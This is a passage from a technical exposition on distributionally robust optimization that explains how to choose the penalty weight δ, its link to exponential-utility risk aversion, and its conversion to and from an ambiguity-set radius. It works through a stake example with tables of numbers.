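# Choosing the penalty weight in distributionally robust objectives: ambiguity-set size, sample size and the cost in expected payoff

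## Robust objectives and the penalty weight

A distributionally robust objective scores a decision by its expected payoff under the worst probability model near a reference model, rather than under the reference model alone. Operations researchers use such objectives for inventory and portfolio problems, and economists use them to describe people and governments that distrust their own forecasts. The user has to choose how far the model may vary from the reference, and in one common form of the objective a single number, the penalty weight δ, controls this.

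### Why a fitted decision disappoints

A decision maker chooses x before observing a random quantity Y, and the payoff is f(x,Y). If they knew the distribution of Y, they would choose the x with the highest expected payoff. Usually they have only n past observations, so they use a nominal model, P, in place of the unknown true distribution. P typically gives each observation probability 1/n. The sample-average solution is the x with the highest average payoff on the data.

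Suppose a bettor chooses a stake x and receives xY − x²/2, where Y is the return per unit staked and x²/2 is a cost that grows faster than the stake. If Y has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the expected payoff is x − x²/2 and its variance is 4x². With no allowance for error in the model, the best stake is x = 1, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5 with a variance of 4. The standard deviation of the payoff is then four times its mean, so the bet is risky even for someone who knows all the probabilities.

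If the bettor does not know the mean of Y, the sample-average solution is to stake m, the average of the n observations. On the data, this stake appears to earn m²/2, which averages 0.5 + 2/n over all possible samples. Its expected payoff on new draws is m − m²/2, which averages 0.5 − 2/n. With ten observations, the bettor therefore expects 0.7 on average but gets 0.3. With a hundred, the figures are 0.52 and 0.48.

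The gap arises because lucky draws raise m, so the bettor stakes more, and also make the larger stake look good. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, the highest of several uncertain estimates is, on average, at least as high as the best of the true values. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a correction for this bias, whose leading term is of order 1/n, like the gap of 4/n in the stake example. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent error of standard deviation one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Other fields found the same effect under other names, including error maximisation, optimization bias and overfitting (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

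More data makes the disappointment smaller but not much rarer. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability that the fitted decision does worse than it looked does not vanish as the sample grows. In the stake example, the decision looks better than it is whenever m lands above 1, which for a symmetric distribution happens half the time at any n. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) requires the probability of this event, which it calls out-of-sample disappointment, to fall exponentially with the sample size, and shows that the sample average does not meet this requirement. That is a demanding standard. At ten thousand observations the gap in the stake example is 0.0004 on average, and a bettor might reasonably not care how often the decision does worse than it looked.

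### Measuring how far one model is from another

A robust objective needs a measure of the distance between an alternative model Q and the nominal model P. A divergence is such a measure: zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The family in widest use, the φ-divergences, takes the ratio of Q's probability to P's for each outcome, applies a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, and averages the results under P. The choice φ(t) = t ln t gives relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a finite list of outcomes is

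D(Q|P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

In words, it is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the expectation under Q.

As a small example, let Y equal 3 or −1 with probability one half each, which gives the mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 that the stake example requires. If Q lowers the probability of the good outcome to 0.4, the relative entropy is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) = −0.089 + 0.109 = 0.020. Lowering the probability to 0.1 gives 0.37, so a shift four times as large produces about eighteen times the relative entropy. Relative entropy rises steeply when an outcome is rare under the nominal model and common under the alternative. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture with worked code, computes 3.82 for a nominal probability of 0.01 and an alternative of 0.9. Relative entropy is also asymmetric, and swapping those two models gives 2.22.

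The penalty is infinite for any alternative that gives positive probability to an outcome to which P gives none. When P is the empirical distribution of the data, the alternatives can therefore reweight the observations but cannot include a value that nobody has observed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the worst case as an adversary reweighting the sample on a fixed budget. Distances based on moving probability from one value to another allow alternatives that include unobserved values.

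### The two objectives

The constrained objective fixes a radius ρ and protects against every model inside it:

maximise over x the minimum of E_Q[f(x,Y)] over all Q with D(Q|P) ≤ ρ.

The models inside the radius make up the ambiguity set. The penalised objective has no boundary and puts a price on distance:

maximise over x the minimum over all Q of E_Q[f(x,Y)] + (1/δ) D(Q|P).

For a given decision, the inner problem minimises, over models Q, the payoff plus a penalty of 1/δ for each unit of divergence from P. A model far from P is therefore the minimiser only if it makes the payoff much lower. The minimising Q is the worst-case model for that decision. When δ is small, the penalty is large and the decision is only slightly cautious.

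The table shows the calculation for a stake of 1 when Y is 3 or −1. Each row is a candidate model, and the last two columns give the expected payoff plus the penalty for two values of δ.

| Probability that Y = 3 | Expected payoff | Relative entropy | Total at δ = 0.1 | Total at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (nominal) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.082 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
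| 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.193 | 1.23 | −0.51 |
| 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.368 | 2.58 | −0.73 |
| 0 | −1.50 | 0.693 | 5.43 | −0.81 |

At δ = 0.1 the penalty is 10 per unit, and the total is lowest at a probability of about 0.4. At δ = 1 the penalty is so low that the worst-case probability of the good outcome is close to zero (0.02 at the exact minimum). The bettor picks the stake whose lowest total is highest, which is about 0.7 for δ = 0.1 and about 0.2 for δ = 1.

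At δ = 0 the penalty weight is infinite, so Q must equal P and the objective returns the sample-average solution. As δ grows without limit, the weight falls to zero, and each decision is judged by its payoff in the worst outcome possible under P. In the example, any positive stake then faces Y = −1 and any negative stake faces Y = 3, so the best choice is to stake nothing. The constrained form has the same two extremes. At ρ = 0 it is the ordinary problem, and once ρ reaches 0.693 the ambiguity set in the example contains every distribution over the two outcomes. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between stochastic optimization, which assumes one distribution, and robust optimization, which assumes none. When payoffs have no lower bound, as with normally distributed shocks, the penalised minimum can drop to minus infinity if the penalty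 weight is below some threshold. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, admit only weights above it.

The constrained and penalised forms respond differently to a change of stake. In the constrained form with ρ = 0.020, the worst-case model cuts the probability of the good outcome to 0.4 for every positive stake. In the penalised form with δ = 0.1, it cuts the probability to 0.4 for a stake of 1 but only to 0.45 for a stake of 0.5, because a smaller stake reduces the loss from a given divergence while the penalty stays the same. Hansen and colleagues showed that any constrained problem nonetheless has a penalised problem with the same solution, though the matching weight depends on the problem. The penalised form can also be interpreted as ordinary risk aversion with coefficient δ.

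Notation varies across this literature. The δ in the penalised objective above follows Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. Economists usually write θ for 1/δ, so a larger θ means less caution. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) uses λ in the same way, with infinite λ meaning no concern about misspecification. Blanchet and colleagues use δ for the radius of the ambiguity set, and Hansen and colleagues use it for a discount rate. Many papers in operations research minimise costs, which turns the inner minimum into a maximum.

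### Where the objectives came from

The constrained form began in operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, by maximising expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra credit Delage and Ye with the name "distributionally robust optimization". Distributions with the same mean and variance can look very different, and some are implausible given ample data. Kuhn and colleagues recount that this led Ben-Tal and colleagues in 2013 to use neighbourhoods of a reference distribution instead.

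The penalised form came from control engineering, where it was used to steer systems whose shocks might not follow the assumed normal distribution. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent trace the use of relative entropy in that field from Jacobson in 1973 through Whittle to Petersen, James and Dupuis in 2000. Hansen and Sargent brought the approach into economics from 1995 on. In a 2002 paper with colleagues, they connected it to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of choice with several priors, and noted that the penalised version is the easier of the two to solve in problems that run over time.

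### Sampling error and misspecification

People want caution for two reasons, which pull the choice of δ in different directions. One is sampling error, the gap between the data and the true distribution that comes from having few observations. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, call it perhaps the mildest source of overfitting, since it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bettor's average m typically misses the true mean by 2/√n, which is 0.4 at 25 observations and 0.1 at 400.

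Misspecification is an error in the model that more data of the same kind does not remove. Suppose the mean of Y drops from 1 to 0.5 after the last observation. A bettor with a million old observations stakes 1 and earns nothing on average, whereas a stake of 0.5 would have earned 0.125. Caution helps in this case, but it protects only against a drop in the mean. If the mean had risen to 1.5, a stake of 0.5 would have earned 0.625 on average, and a stake of 1 would have earned 1.

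Models can be misspecified for reasons other than change over time. Instruments measure imprecisely, and Bennouna and Van Parys stress that collecting more readings from them does not help. More broadly, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues argue that every model is a deliberate simplification, so a decision maker may fear that none of the models under consideration is right. Authors also define misspecification differently. Gotoh and colleagues include estimation error, while Bennouna and Van Parys reserve the term for data sets in which a small fraction of the points is wholly corrupted.

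Researchers disagree about whether a worst case is the right response to corrupted data. Blanchet and colleagues reason that the corruption happens before the decision, so the analyst can try to undo it, and they connect the classical remedies with optimising under the *best* model near the data. Bennouna and Van Parys guard against the same corruption with a worst case. The argument from timing seems to favour Blanchet and colleagues when the aim is accurate estimation, but it is weaker when the aim is to guarantee a minimum payoff.

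If sampling error is the only concern, caution should decrease as observations accumulate, and a bettor with an endless, trustworthy record should stake 1. A longer record does not justify less caution about misspecification. Most real problems involve both, and a sample cannot reveal a change that happens after it is collected. Extra caution also does not reliably raise the average payoff. In one of Gotoh and colleagues' two opening examples, a little extra caution raised the average payoff on resampled data, but in the other, any amount lowered it. The bettor can justify any stake between 0 and 1 by some choice of δ. How should the bettor choose δ, and how should it depend on the number of observations n?

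## The weight as a coefficient of risk aversion

The penalty weight δ is easier to choose if it has a meaning outside the robust problem. When the divergence is relative entropy, the penalised objective ranks decisions in exactly the same order as an expected-utility maximiser who trusts the nominal model completely and has a coefficient of risk aversion equal to δ. With other divergences, the match is approximate and holds only when δ is small.

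### From the worst case to exponential utility

Fix a decision, and suppose the nominal model gives outcome i probability pᵢ and the decision pays fᵢ there. The inner problem chooses probabilities qᵢ, adding up to one, to minimise

Σ qᵢfᵢ + (1/δ) Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot lower the total. The derivative with respect to qᵢ, which is fᵢ + (1/δ)(ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1), must therefore be the same for every outcome. So ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals −δfᵢ plus a constant, and the worst-case model is

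qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−δfᵢ)/Z, with Z = E_P[exp(−δf)],

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If one outcome pays a unit less than another, the tilt multiplies its relative odds by e^δ, and no outcome that was possible under P drops to zero.

To find the value of the minimum, put ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −δfᵢ − ln Z into the penalty, which becomes −E_Q[f] − (1/δ) ln Z. The expected payoff cancels, and what remains is

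−(1/δ) ln E_P[exp(−δf)].

Chamberlain (2020), in *Robust Decision Theory and Econometrics*, credits the general formula, for bounded payoffs, to Dupuis and Ellis. In the economics of risk, the same formula gives the certainty equivalent of f for someone with the utility function u(w) = −exp(−δw), which is the sure amount c for which exp(−δc) = E_P[exp(−δf)]. The usual measure of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals δ for this function at every level of wealth.

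In the two-outcome example, a stake of 1 pays 2.5 or −1.5. At δ = 0.1 the average of exp(−0.25) and exp(0.15) is 0.970, which gives a certainty equivalent of 0.30. This equals the lowest total found earlier by trying one model after another. The tilt gives the good outcome a probability of 0.40, which also matches the earlier result.

If Y is instead normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the formula has a closed form. The payoff xY − x²/2 is normal with mean x − x²/2 and variance 4x², and its certainty equivalent is

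x − x²/2 − 2δx².

Setting the derivative 1 − x − 4δx to zero gives the robust stake, 1/(1 + 4δ). It is 0.71 at δ = 0.1, 0.5 at δ = 0.25 and 0.2 at δ = 1. In the worst-case model, the standard deviation is still 2, but the mean falls from 1 to 1 − 4δx, which equals 1/(1 + 4δ) at the robust stake. A risk-neutral bettor who believed in that lower mean would stake the same amount.

### Small weights and other divergences

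For a normal payoff the objective is exactly the mean minus δ/2 times the variance. Something close to this holds for any nominal model with moderate tails and any smooth φ-divergence, provided δ is small. To see why, write L for the ratio of Q's probability to P's, which averages 1 under P. The inner problem minimises E_P[Lf] + (1/δ)E_P[φ(L)]. When δ is small the penalty keeps L close to 1, where φ(L) is approximately φ′(1)(L − 1) + ½φ″(1)(L − 1)². The linear term averages to zero, so the problem is approximately to minimise

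E_P[f] + E_P[(L − 1)f] + (φ″(1)/2δ) E_P[(L − 1)²].

The solution is L − 1 = −(δ/φ″(1))(f − E_P[f]), so outcomes lose probability in proportion to how far they pay above the average. This lowers the expected payoff by δ/φ″(1) times the variance, the penalty adds half of that back, and the objective becomes

E_P[f] − (δ/(2φ″(1))) Var_P[f] + smaller terms.

Gotoh and colleagues credit this expansion to their earlier paper, *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018), which treats the variance as a measure of sensitivity to misspecification. If a decision pays the same in every outcome, its variance is zero and no reweighting of the outcomes can lower its expected payoff. The variance term in the worst-case expected payoff is twice the one in the penalised value, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust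 Optimization* (2025), which works with costs, reports the larger term, a rise in expected cost of δ/φ″(1) times the variance under the worst-case model.

The curvature φ″(1) of the generator φ at the point where the two models agree sets how fast the penalty grows as Q begins to move away from P. A generator with twice the curvature needs twice the weight to produce the same caution. Authors sometimes scale the generator differently for what they call the same divergence. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) writes the chi-square distance with (t − 1)², while Chamberlain includes a factor of one half. Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing (2020), in *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, use the Cressie-Read family, which has a parameter η and contains relative entropy as the limiting case η = 1. The generator's curvature at 1 is the same for every η.

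| Divergence | Generator φ(t) | φ″(1) | Weight that matches δ = 0.1 under relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | t ln t | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-square, as in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* | (t − 1)² | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chi-square, as in Chamberlain | ½(t − 1)² | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cressie-Read, any η | (1 − η + ηt − t^η)/(η(1 − η)) | 1 | 0.1 |

### Where the approximation fails

In the two-outcome example with a stake of 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 4. At δ = 0.1 the expansion gives 0.30, correct to two decimals. At δ = 1 it gives −1.5, whereas the exact value under relative entropy is −0.83. At δ = 2 it gives −3.5, although the bettor cannot lose more than 1.5. Gotoh and colleagues state that nothing about large δ can be inferred from their small-δ results.

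The variance also penalizes a decision for outcomes above the mean. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has mean 1 and variance 9. At δ = 0.5 the expansion gives it a value of −1.25, so a bettor who relied on the expansion would refuse the ticket, while the exact formula gives 0.21. The next terms of the expansion, which involve skewness and kurtosis, correct for this when δ is small enough.

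Divergences with equal curvature also give different results as δ grows. With Chamberlain's chi-square generator, the probability of the good outcome in the two-outcome example falls to zero at δ = 0.5, and the value at δ = 1 is −1.0. Under relative entropy, that probability is always positive.

Heavy tails cause a worse failure. Suppose a decision produces a loss that follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. The exact value is (1/δ) ln(1 − 2δ), which is −2.2 at δ = 0.1 and −4.0 at δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.5 it reaches minus infinity, while the expansion still gives −3. Hansen and colleagues imposed a threshold of this kind on the penalty in their control problems. If the tail of the losses falls off only as a power of their size, as in common models of insurance claims, the expectation of exp(−δf) is infinite for every positive δ. The variance may still be finite, so the expansion may not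 reveal the failure.

With data, the objective is always finite because it averages over n observations. But moving all the probability onto the worst observation adds a penalty of only (ln n)/δ, so the objective can never exceed the worst observed payoff plus (ln n)/δ. At δ = 1 and n = 1,000, (ln n)/δ is 6.9. When losses have a power tail, the largest loss in the sample grows faster than ln n, so the same δ makes the decision maker more pessimistic as the sample grows. The chi-square penalty is safer here, because with Chamberlain's generator the objective never falls below the mean minus δ/2 times the variance.

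### The units of δ

Because δ multiplies a payoff inside an exponential, its unit is the reciprocal of the payoff's unit. Restating payoffs in cents multiplies f by 100, so the penalty must rise by the same factor to leave the ranking of decisions unchanged. This means 1/δ becomes 100/δ, and the equivalent weight is δ/100. If the bettor's payoffs are in dollars and δ is 0.1, the stake is 0.71. Converting the payoffs to cents but leaving δ at 0.1 is equivalent to using a weight of 10 per dollar, and the stake falls to 0.024.

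Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proves the corresponding result for θ = 1/δ. If two versions of the objective describe the same choices and one measures utility on a scale α times as large, its θ must be α times as large too. He compares this to adjusting a coefficient of absolute risk aversion when the currency changes.

The same difficulty arises without any change of currency. A weight that suits a shop's weekly stock order is far too cautious for a chain with a thousand times the turnover, if the chain can bear proportionally larger losses. Before copying a weight from one problem to another, it helps to compare the product of δ and the standard deviation of the payoff, which has no units. In the stake example it is 0.2 at δ = 0.1 and a stake of 1, and the objective deducts half of that, a tenth of a standard deviation. (A fixed radius leads to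 a penalty on the standard deviation, which rescales along with the payoff.)

An investor who grows richer over time also faces this problem. Suppose f is already a utility u(w) of wealth. Applying the exponential formula to it gives a total absolute risk aversion of −u″/u′ + δu′. With the power utility common in finance, w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ measures aversion to proportional gains and losses, the total relative risk aversion is γ + δw^(1−γ). For γ = 3 and δ = 3, this is 6 at a wealth of 1 and 3.03 at a wealth of 10. The part due to concern about the model falls from 3 to 0.03 only because marginal utility falls as wealth rises.

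Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, removes this wealth effect, and robustness then sharply reduces the demand for stocks. As Pathak (2002) explains in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, the method lets θ vary in proportion to the investor's value function V, with θ = (1 − γ)V/λ, so that the wealth terms cancel. An investor who trusts the model puts a fraction (μ − r)/(γσ²) of wealth into stocks, where μ − r is their expected return above the safe rate and σ is their volatility. Maenhout's rescaling replaces γ with γ + λ in this formula. With an excess return of 6%, a volatility of 20% and γ = 3, an investor who trusts the model puts half of wealth into stocks, and λ = 3 cuts this to one quarter. Since λ is a pure number, a change of currency does not affect it.

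Pathak objects that the rescaling is more than a change of units. The argument linking the penalised problem to a worst case over a fixed set of models requires a constant θ, so it fails if θ varies with V. Pathak also argues that with one risky asset, extra risk aversion cannot be distinguished from a lower expected return, since some λ reproduces any given cut in the mean. The objection is sound as decision theory, but applied work did not follow it. Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing keep the rescaling so that the problem does not depend on the scale of wealth. They also find that under Cressie-Read divergences other than relative entropy, the investor's effective risk aversion changes over time. After good shocks, it falls when η is below 1 and rises when η is above 1.

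### Taste or doubt

The formula leaves open whether δ measures an ordinary dislike of risk or doubt about the nominal model. Strzalecki interprets θ as the decision maker's degree of trust in the reference probabilities. His results also show that choices among bets on events with no stated probabilities cannot, on their own, distinguish a robust decision maker from an expected-utility maximiser with a more curved utility function. Problems that start from data usually involve only such bets, since all the uncertainty comes from Y. A bettor who stakes 0.5 could therefore distrust the model at δ = 0.25, or trust it and dislike risk to that degree.

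Comparing bets with known and unknown probabilities separates the two. Strzalecki uses Ellsberg's urns: one holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the other 100 balls in unknown proportion. Most people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No expected-utility maximiser has this preference, because indifference between the colours puts the probability of red at one half in both urns. The robust objective can reproduce it by tilting only the unstated probabilities. For a person who is neutral towards known risks, with δ = 0.01 per dollar, a bet that pays $100 is worth $50 on the known urn and $38 on the unknown urn. Strzalecki proposes estimating the curvature of utility from the price of the known bet, and then θ from the price of the unknown bet.

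Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterise a family of preferences in which people judge each choice by the minimum, over distributions Q, of expected utility plus a penalty c(Q) for departing from their beliefs. The utility function captures attitudes to risk and the penalty captures attitudes to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The family includes relative-entropy penalties and fixed ambiguity sets, for which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside. Strzalecki adds Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same whenever some event fails to occur, the size of that common payoff should not affect which bet a person prefers. Within the family, provided at least three separate events matter to the person, only the relative-entropy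 penalty (with ordinary expected utility as its limit) satisfies this principle. With any other divergence, no single utility function applied to the payoffs reproduces the choices, and "coefficient of risk aversion" describes δ only approximately.

Pathak questions the doubt interpretation, asking why a decision maker who knows the reference model well enough to measure distances from it should act as if something worse were true. One answer, from Strzalecki's interpretation, is that the reference is only a best guess. The exponential formula also shows that a decision maker can act on the worst-case model without believing it.

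A more practical difficulty is that δ sets how much doubt there is but not which probabilities are in doubt. Chamberlain considers an urn with 30 balls of colour A and 60 that are B or C in unknown proportion, with equal chances for all three as the reference. If the alternative models may change any probability, a bet paying 1 on A and a bet paying 1 on B are both worth 0.24 at δ = 1, although the chance of A is known to be one third. If the alternatives may change only the split between B and C, the bet on A is worth 0.33 and, taking all splits as equally likely in the reference, the bet on B is worth 0.31. Both calculations use the same δ, but only the second reproduces the preference for known odds. Hansen and Sargent treat doubts about a statistical model separately from doubts about the prior weights on its parameters, which allows different degrees of confidence in each.

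Even a well-chosen δ combines how much uncertainty people perceive with how averse they are to it. Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2015), in *The structure of variational preferences*, show that many cost functions can represent the same choices. The smallest characterises the person's attitude to uncertainty, and the largest the uncertainty the person perceives. Maenhout's results are also evidence against treating δ purely as a taste parameter, because the effective risk aversion that robustness produces is specific to the investor's environment, unlike a standard preference parameter.

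For someone choosing δ, the distinction matters most when data accumulate. A bettor who dislikes risk at δ = 0.25 should stake 0.5 after 25 observations and still stake 0.5 after a million, whereas caution about sampling error should fade as the record grows. The cleanest way to separate the two motives is to put the dislike of known risk into f, as a utility function, and reserve δ for doubt about the distribution. A user who uses δ for both cannot let it fall to zero, however long the record, because more data does not reduce the part that reflects risk aversion.

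## Converting the size of an ambiguity set into a weight

A bettor who reserves δ for doubt about the distribution must still decide how much doubt is reasonable. Statisticians usually express this as a radius ρ, because a sample gives information about how far the true distribution is likely to be from the data. (The next section covers how large ρ should be at a given sample size.) Lagrange duality, the standard method for replacing a constraint with a penalty, converts the radius into a weight of 1/δ, which is the multiplier on the constraint.

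### The multiplier on the constraint

Fix a decision with payoff f, and let λ be a price per unit of divergence. For any λ ≥ 0, consider

E_Q[f] + λ(D(Q|P) − ρ).

For a model inside the ambiguity set, the term in λ is zero or negative, so the expression is at most E_Q[f]. Its minimum over all models is therefore no higher than the worst expected payoff inside the set, and every λ gives a lower bound on the worst case. Expected payoff is linear in Q and divergence is convex in Q, so for positive ρ the highest of these bounds equals the worst case exactly. With λ = 1/δ, the minimum over Q is the penalised value minus ρ/δ. Under relative entropy, the exponential formula for the penalised value then gives

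worst expected payoff within ρ = max over δ > 0 of { −(1/δ) ln E_P[exp(−δf)] − ρ/δ }.

This replaces a search over probability distributions with a search over one number. The derivative of the bound with respect to λ is D(Q|P) − ρ, where Q is the worst-case model for that λ. The derivative is zero at the optimal λ, so the matching weight is the one whose worst-case model lies exactly on the boundary of the ambiguity set. The multiplier also gives the effect of a larger set on the worst-case payoff, which falls by 1/δ times any small increase in ρ.

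To choose the decision as well, the bettor maximises over x and δ together, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. Write K(ρ) for the best constrained value and V(δ) for the best penalised value. Then

K(ρ) = max over δ of { V(δ) − ρ/δ }.

In a working version of *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) prove this for continuous-time control problems. The opposite formula, V(δ) = min over ρ of { K(ρ) + ρ/δ }, also requires that fixing the worst model before the decision give the same value as fixing the decision first. This condition holds in the stake example, where the payoff is concave in the stake and the bettor can stake any amount.

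### The rule for small radii

With the small-δ expansion from the last section, the constrained value under relative entropy is approximately the maximum over δ of

E_P[f] − (δ/2) Var f − ρ/δ.

The first deduction grows with δ and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

δ ≈ √(2ρ/Var f).

Each deduction is then half of √(2ρ Var f), so the constrained objective is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. This formula and the multiplier, the standard deviation divided by √(2ρ), are exact for a normal payoff. Kuhn and colleagues give the same multiplier for a loss that is linear in normally distributed variables.

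In the two-outcome example with a stake of 1, the rule gives δ = 0.10 at ρ = 0.020, which is correct to two decimals. At ρ = 0.368 it gives 0.43, while the exact weight is 0.55. At ρ = 0.693, the largest radius that matters in this example, it gives 0.59, while the exact weight is infinite.

Because the deduction grows with the square root of ρ, each further increase in the radius adds less to it. If Y is normal and the stake is 1, a radius of 0.0001 lowers the worst-case payoff by 0.03, and a radius a hundred times larger lowers it by 0.28, ten times as much. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, define a decision's sensitivity as the rate at which its worst-case expected cost rises when the ambiguity set first expands. For smooth divergences they measure this rate against √ρ, because the rate per unit of ρ is infinite at zero.

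Ma, Leung and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, derive the version for any smooth φ-divergence:

δ ≈ √(2ρφ″(1)/Var f), with objective E_P[f] − √(2ρ Var f/φ″(1)).

A generator with twice the curvature therefore needs twice the radius and twice the weight to produce the same caution. For example, a radius of 0.0192 under relative entropy corresponds to 0.0384 under the chi-square distance written with (t − 1)².

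The rule fails for total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in probability, because its generator has a kink where the two models agree. Gotoh, Kim and Lim find that the worst case worsens in proportion to ρ itself, at a rate of half the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the two-outcome example with a stake of 1, the rate is 2. If the penalty is above 2 per unit (δ below 0.5), the worst-case model is the same as the nominal model, so a bettor with such a weight stakes 1, as they would if they trusted the nominal model.

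Ma and colleagues remark that a manager would struggle to relate a radius of 0.01 to sales or portfolio returns, and they translate the radius into a limit on the chance of a large loss. In their illustration, ρ = 0.01 has the same effect as requiring at most a 2% chance of a return below −13%. This translation depends on the nominal distribution and on which portfolios the investor may hold, so it has to be redone for each problem. If the payoff is normal, the radius can be read more simply as a percentile of the payoff, the one that lies √(2ρ) standard deviations below the mean. At ρ = 0.01 this is the 44th percentile, so a decision maker with this radius is only slightly more cautious than one who maximises the median.

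### The stake example

When Y is normal, the constrained objective for a positive stake x is x − x²/2 − 2√(2ρ)x. The best stake is 1 − 2√(2ρ). The payoff's standard deviation is 2x, so the matching weight is √(2ρ)/(2x).

At ρ = 0.0192, √(2ρ) is 0.196, the stake is 0.608 and δ is 0.161. The penalised formula from the last section, 1/(1 + 4δ), gives the same stake. At ρ = 0.0048, the stake is 0.804 and δ is 0.061. Dividing the radius by four halves √(2ρ), which would halve δ if the stake stayed the same. But the stake also rises by about a third, and the standard deviation rises in proportion, so δ falls by a factor of 2.6.

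Using the variance at the sample-average solution gives the wrong weight. At a stake of 1 and ρ = 0.0192, the rule gives δ = 0.098, and the bettor then stakes 0.72, well above the 0.608 that corresponds to the radius. Repeating the calculation with the variance at each new stake corrects this. The stake falls to 0.65, then 0.62, and converges to 0.608.

The constrained and penalised objectives give the same stake but different values. At ρ = 0.0192 the constrained value is 0.185 and the penalised value is 0.304, a difference of ρ/δ. Only the constrained value is a lower bound on the expected payoff under every model in the set, so a user who solves the penalised problem can subtract ρ/δ to get a guarantee.

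The difference in value matters when the bettor has other options, such as a sure payment of 0.25 in place of the bet. The bettor takes the payment if ρ is fixed at 0.0192 but keeps the bet if δ is fixed at 0.161. An observer who sees only a stake of 0.608 cannot tell which objective produced it. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, a 2018 paper on estimating such models, reaches the same conclusion for choices over time: the two kinds of preference are observationally equivalent, yet they rank sequences of actions differently. The matching weight is specific to a decision problem, and adding an alternative can change it.

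### Fixing the radius or fixing the weight

A bettor with the constrained objective stakes nothing when ρ is 0.125 or more. Lowering the mean of a normal variable by d while keeping its variance σ² produces a distribution whose relative entropy from the original is d²/(2σ²), so a model in which Y has mean 0 is at a relative entropy of 0.125. Once the set contains that model, every positive stake has a negative worst-case payoff. A bettor with the penalised objective always stakes something, because the worst-case mean, 1 − 4δx, is close to 1 when the stake x is small.

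In this example, a weight of δ implies a radius of 2δ²/(1 + 4δ)². The radius approaches 0.125 as δ grows but never reaches it, so finite weights correspond only to radii below 0.125. Larger radii correspond to an infinite weight, meaning a multiplier of zero.

More generally, a bettor with a fixed radius declines any bet whose mean return is less than √(2ρ) times its standard deviation. This is plausible behaviour for someone who suspects that an apparent advantage may be due to chance. It is less attractive when the decision maker has to act anyway, as a shop does when it orders stock.

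The radius has no units, while the weight is measured per unit of payoff. When the problem changes, a user can hold only one of them constant. The table starts from the matched radius and weight above and changes one feature of the problem at a time.

| Problem | Stake with ρ fixed at 0.0192 | Matching δ | Stake with δ fixed at 0.161 | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.608 | 0.161 | 0.608 | 0.0192 |
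| All payoffs ten times as large | 0.608 | 0.016 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Standard deviation of Y is 4 | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Mean of Y is 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.907 | 0.304 | 0.0048 |

Multiplying payoffs by ten does not change the constrained stake but reduces the penalised stake by more than three quarters. Halving the mean reduces the penalised stake by half and the constrained stake by more than four fifths.

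A fixed radius seems the better choice when the doubt concerns the distribution of Y and the same data on Y inform several decisions with payoffs of different sizes, because the evidence about Y does not change with the payoffs. A fixed weight is easier to defend as a statement about how much a given loss matters to the decision maker, and it avoids the sudden withdrawal from the bet.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) combines the constraint and penalty forms. A relative-entropy penalty penalizes all departures of the same divergence equally, even those a researcher can rule out in advance. The combined objective uses a hard constraint to exclude the models that can be ruled out and applies the penalty to the rest. The urn calculation in the last section is a simple case, because it allowed only the split between colours B and C to change.

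### Reading the radius off the weight

In practice the easiest way to match the two is to solve the penalised problem repeatedly. With n equally weighted observations and relative entropy, the steps are:

1. Choose a grid of values for δ.
2. For each δ, solve the penalised problem and record the decision and its payoffs f₁, …, fₙ on the data.
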